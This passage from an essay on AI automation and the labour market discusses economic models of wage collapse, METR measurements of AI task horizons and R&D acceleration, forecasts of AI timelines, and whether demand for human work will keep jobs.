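In the last scenario, wages collapse because people crowd into the few remaining tasks before the economy has built enough machines to make human labour scarce again. With the starting values Korinek and Suh chose, machines do 61% of tasks. Their equations imply that if the stock of machines stayed fixed, wages would be 17% lower once machines did 70% of tasks, and 64% lower at 82%. Wages would then stop falling, because the same work would cost the same whether people or machines did it.

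If there are always harder tasks for people to do, the speed of automation matters more than how far it has gone. With the same values, wages grow in the long run as long as machines take over less than 18% of the remaining human tasks each year, and they grow fastest at 9%. These thresholds are only illustrative, and they depend on the supply of everything except labour. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as a mineral, and give it 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario.

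Restrepo's guarantee is consistent with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because the two models use different baselines. Restrepo compares the AI economy with one that has no AI computing, in which people do all the work. Korinek and Suh start with an economy like today's, in which each worker works with a lot of equipment but owns little of it. Full automation lets the owners use that equipment without workers, and the wage falls to what a worker would earn with no machines at all. Workers in their model end up worse off than today, but no worse off than in Restrepo's economy without AI computing.

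Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, study an economy in which machines get ever closer to doing all tasks. They derive a condition for what they call capital dominance, in which all national income goes to capital owners. Near-complete automation alone is not enough to cause capital dominance, which also depends on the ordinary forces that determine wages and the return on capital.

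These models are compatible with the more hopeful result of Autor and Kausik, whose theory also implies that once the labour share has fallen far enough, a further fall reduces wages.

### Changing faster than people can retrain

Workers have usually adapted to automation from one generation to the next, and retirement alone can shrink an occupation by about a quarter in a decade. AI's abilities are improving much faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the longest tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that this length was about an hour in March 2025, is now as much as 27 hours and doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would manage a month's work by autumn 2027 and a year's work by autumn 2028,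 before a student who started a four-year degree in 2026 graduates in 2030.

METR's time horizon measure has limits as a guide to jobs. Its tasks are mostly software work that a computer can check, while many office jobs include decisions whose quality becomes clear only months later. Its 50% success rate is also too low for many employers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *have ai capabilities accelerated* likewise found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

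Those who expect fast change reply that AI now speeds up its own development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR study of Anthropic. The study estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It found that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration, and it found no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. The study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), warns that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

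The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts earlier in its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Everyone who worked on the update now expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. If they are right, the third assumption behind the argument from history has already failed for today's students, at least with respect to AI's abilities.

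Many labour economists expect a much slower effect on jobs. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, is reasonably confident that AI won't cause lasting mass unemployment, which he defines as unemployment at least as bad as in 2009–13 that lasts longer. He expects falling wages and costly job changes for many workers, through a series of transitions that may each be quick but will together take years and probably decades. He notes that AI has not touched large parts of the economy, and that even in software, where it has changed the work most, developers' share of American employment has risen over the past year. He also asks what people would do with all the extra output if AI brought both very fast growth and mass unemployment.

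Outside a few sectors such as software, Berger sees only a small direct effect on jobs so far, even where adoption is relatively high. Slow adoption is another reason to expect gradual change. Only about a fifth of American firms use AI, and better models don't automatically make it faster to fit AI into an established company. But slow adoption would protect workers much less if AI systems could coordinate well enough for firms run mostly by AI to outcompete existing ones, because change would no longer depend on existing firms reorganising. The slow spread of personal computers is a poor guide to that case because those computers could not run rival businesses.

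Limited computing capacity may also slow automation. Restrepo describes two paths to full automation. If computing is scarce, firms automate tasks one by one as capacity grows, and total wages rise throughout. If computing is plentiful but know-how is lacking, firms automate each task as soon as a model can do it. Some workers suddenly lose pay, while those whose tasks cannot yet be automated earn large temporary premiums.

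Restrepo's figures suggest that computing could be scarce for some time. He puts the world's capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, an estimate from 2023, and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains at the lower figure would equal 80,000 times the world's computing capacity. If that capacity doubled every year, it would match them about 16 years after 2023, or 23 at the higher figure. This is a rough guide, because AI doesn't have to reproduce a whole brain to reconcile bank statements, and better algorithms do more with the same chips.

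In a Wall Street Journal survey summarised in Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, prominent economists split almost evenly on whether AI was already reducing employment. Jason Furman put the overall effect at "small to zero". Autor expected effects within five to ten years and warned that institutions were not ready. Employers blamed AI for about 40% of layoffs in May, compared with 4.5% in the whole of 2025, but some may prefer blaming AI to admitting that sales are weak.

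### Work that people want a person to do

Some buyers care whether a person does the work, as well as how good it is. If enough of them do, people will have jobs even when machines can do everything, and the cost of computing won't cap workers' pay, because computers can't supply work done by a person.

Small-scale evidence that people pay extra for human work is easy to find. In experiments published in 2015, Christoph Fuchs and co-authors found that buyers valued the same product more when they believed it was handmade, especially as a gift for someone they loved. Computers have played better chess than the world champion since 1997, but fans still follow human players. Chess provides very few jobs, though, because millions of people can watch the same few grandmasters. Shoppers and bank customers have often chosen the machine when it was cheaper or more convenient, as the spread of mobile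 banking shows.

Care is the most important case because it employs so many people. Restrepo doubts that human contact will protect these jobs. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. In his model, enough computing can make up for any lack of human contact. That is plausible for a diagnosis, where the patient wants the right answer, but less so for an elderly man who looks forward to his care assistant's visit for the company, which a better machine may not give him.

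Wong (2026) bases a more optimistic model on a similar idea in *The Skill Content of AI*. He argues that AI learns from data that contain no first-person experience, so people will keep doing the tasks that depend on it, however cheap computing gets. In his model, pay for those tasks rises as AI makes everything else cheaper. The weak point is the claim that customers need the experience itself. AI has learned from many diaries and memoirs, and some clients may accept a convincing account of grief from it even though it has never grieved.

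Law and trust also protect jobs. Judges decide cases and auditors sign accounts because the law requires a person who can answer for the result. But this requirement doesn't cover the work that leads up to the signature. If AI prepares the accounts, one auditor might sign for ten times as many companies, and the juniors who used to check the figures would have no work left. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for those that society keeps for people although machines could do them, such as the jobs of priests, judges and lawmakers, and they expect some of these to come under pressure. If AI judges proved fairer and more consistent than human judges, it would be hard to justify leaving decisions about people's freedom to humans.

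METR's tests show that models are still relatively bad at some things, including taste and judgement. Better models could remove this human advantage in quality, but not a customer's wish to deal with a person.

The number of jobs depends on how people divide their spending between human services and machine-made products. Suppose they now spend 20% of their money on services for which they want a person, and machine-made products become ten times cheaper relative to those services:

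| Machine-made products bought for each human service | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|
| 3.2 times as many as before | 44% |
| 10 times as many | 20% |
| 100 times as many | 2% |

In the first row, people soon have enough machine-made products and spend much of what they save on care, teaching and live music, so labour's share of income more than doubles. In the last row, cheap entertainment and AI tutors replace human services, and almost all spending goes to the owners of machines. The past looks more like the first row, since spending moved to services as food and manufactured goods became cheaper. But those goods were poor substitutes for a teacher or a nurse, and AI may be a better substitute.

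In *Growth, Automation and the Long-Run Share of Labor* (2021), some sectors can still depend on human workers at any date, and workers keep moving to them as machines take over others. But the labour share of income still falls to zero if very rich people eventually divide each extra dollar in the same way as the last, because demand in the remaining human sectors then doesn't grow enough to employ everyone at rising relative pay.

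Governments could reserve more work for people, but this would reduce output. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, a government slows automation from year 14 to make wages grow as fast as possible. Wages rise steadily instead of collapsing, but the economy eventually produces only a small fraction of what it could have. Bond and Kremens favour a tax-funded basic income, which would let automation continue and share out what the machines produce.
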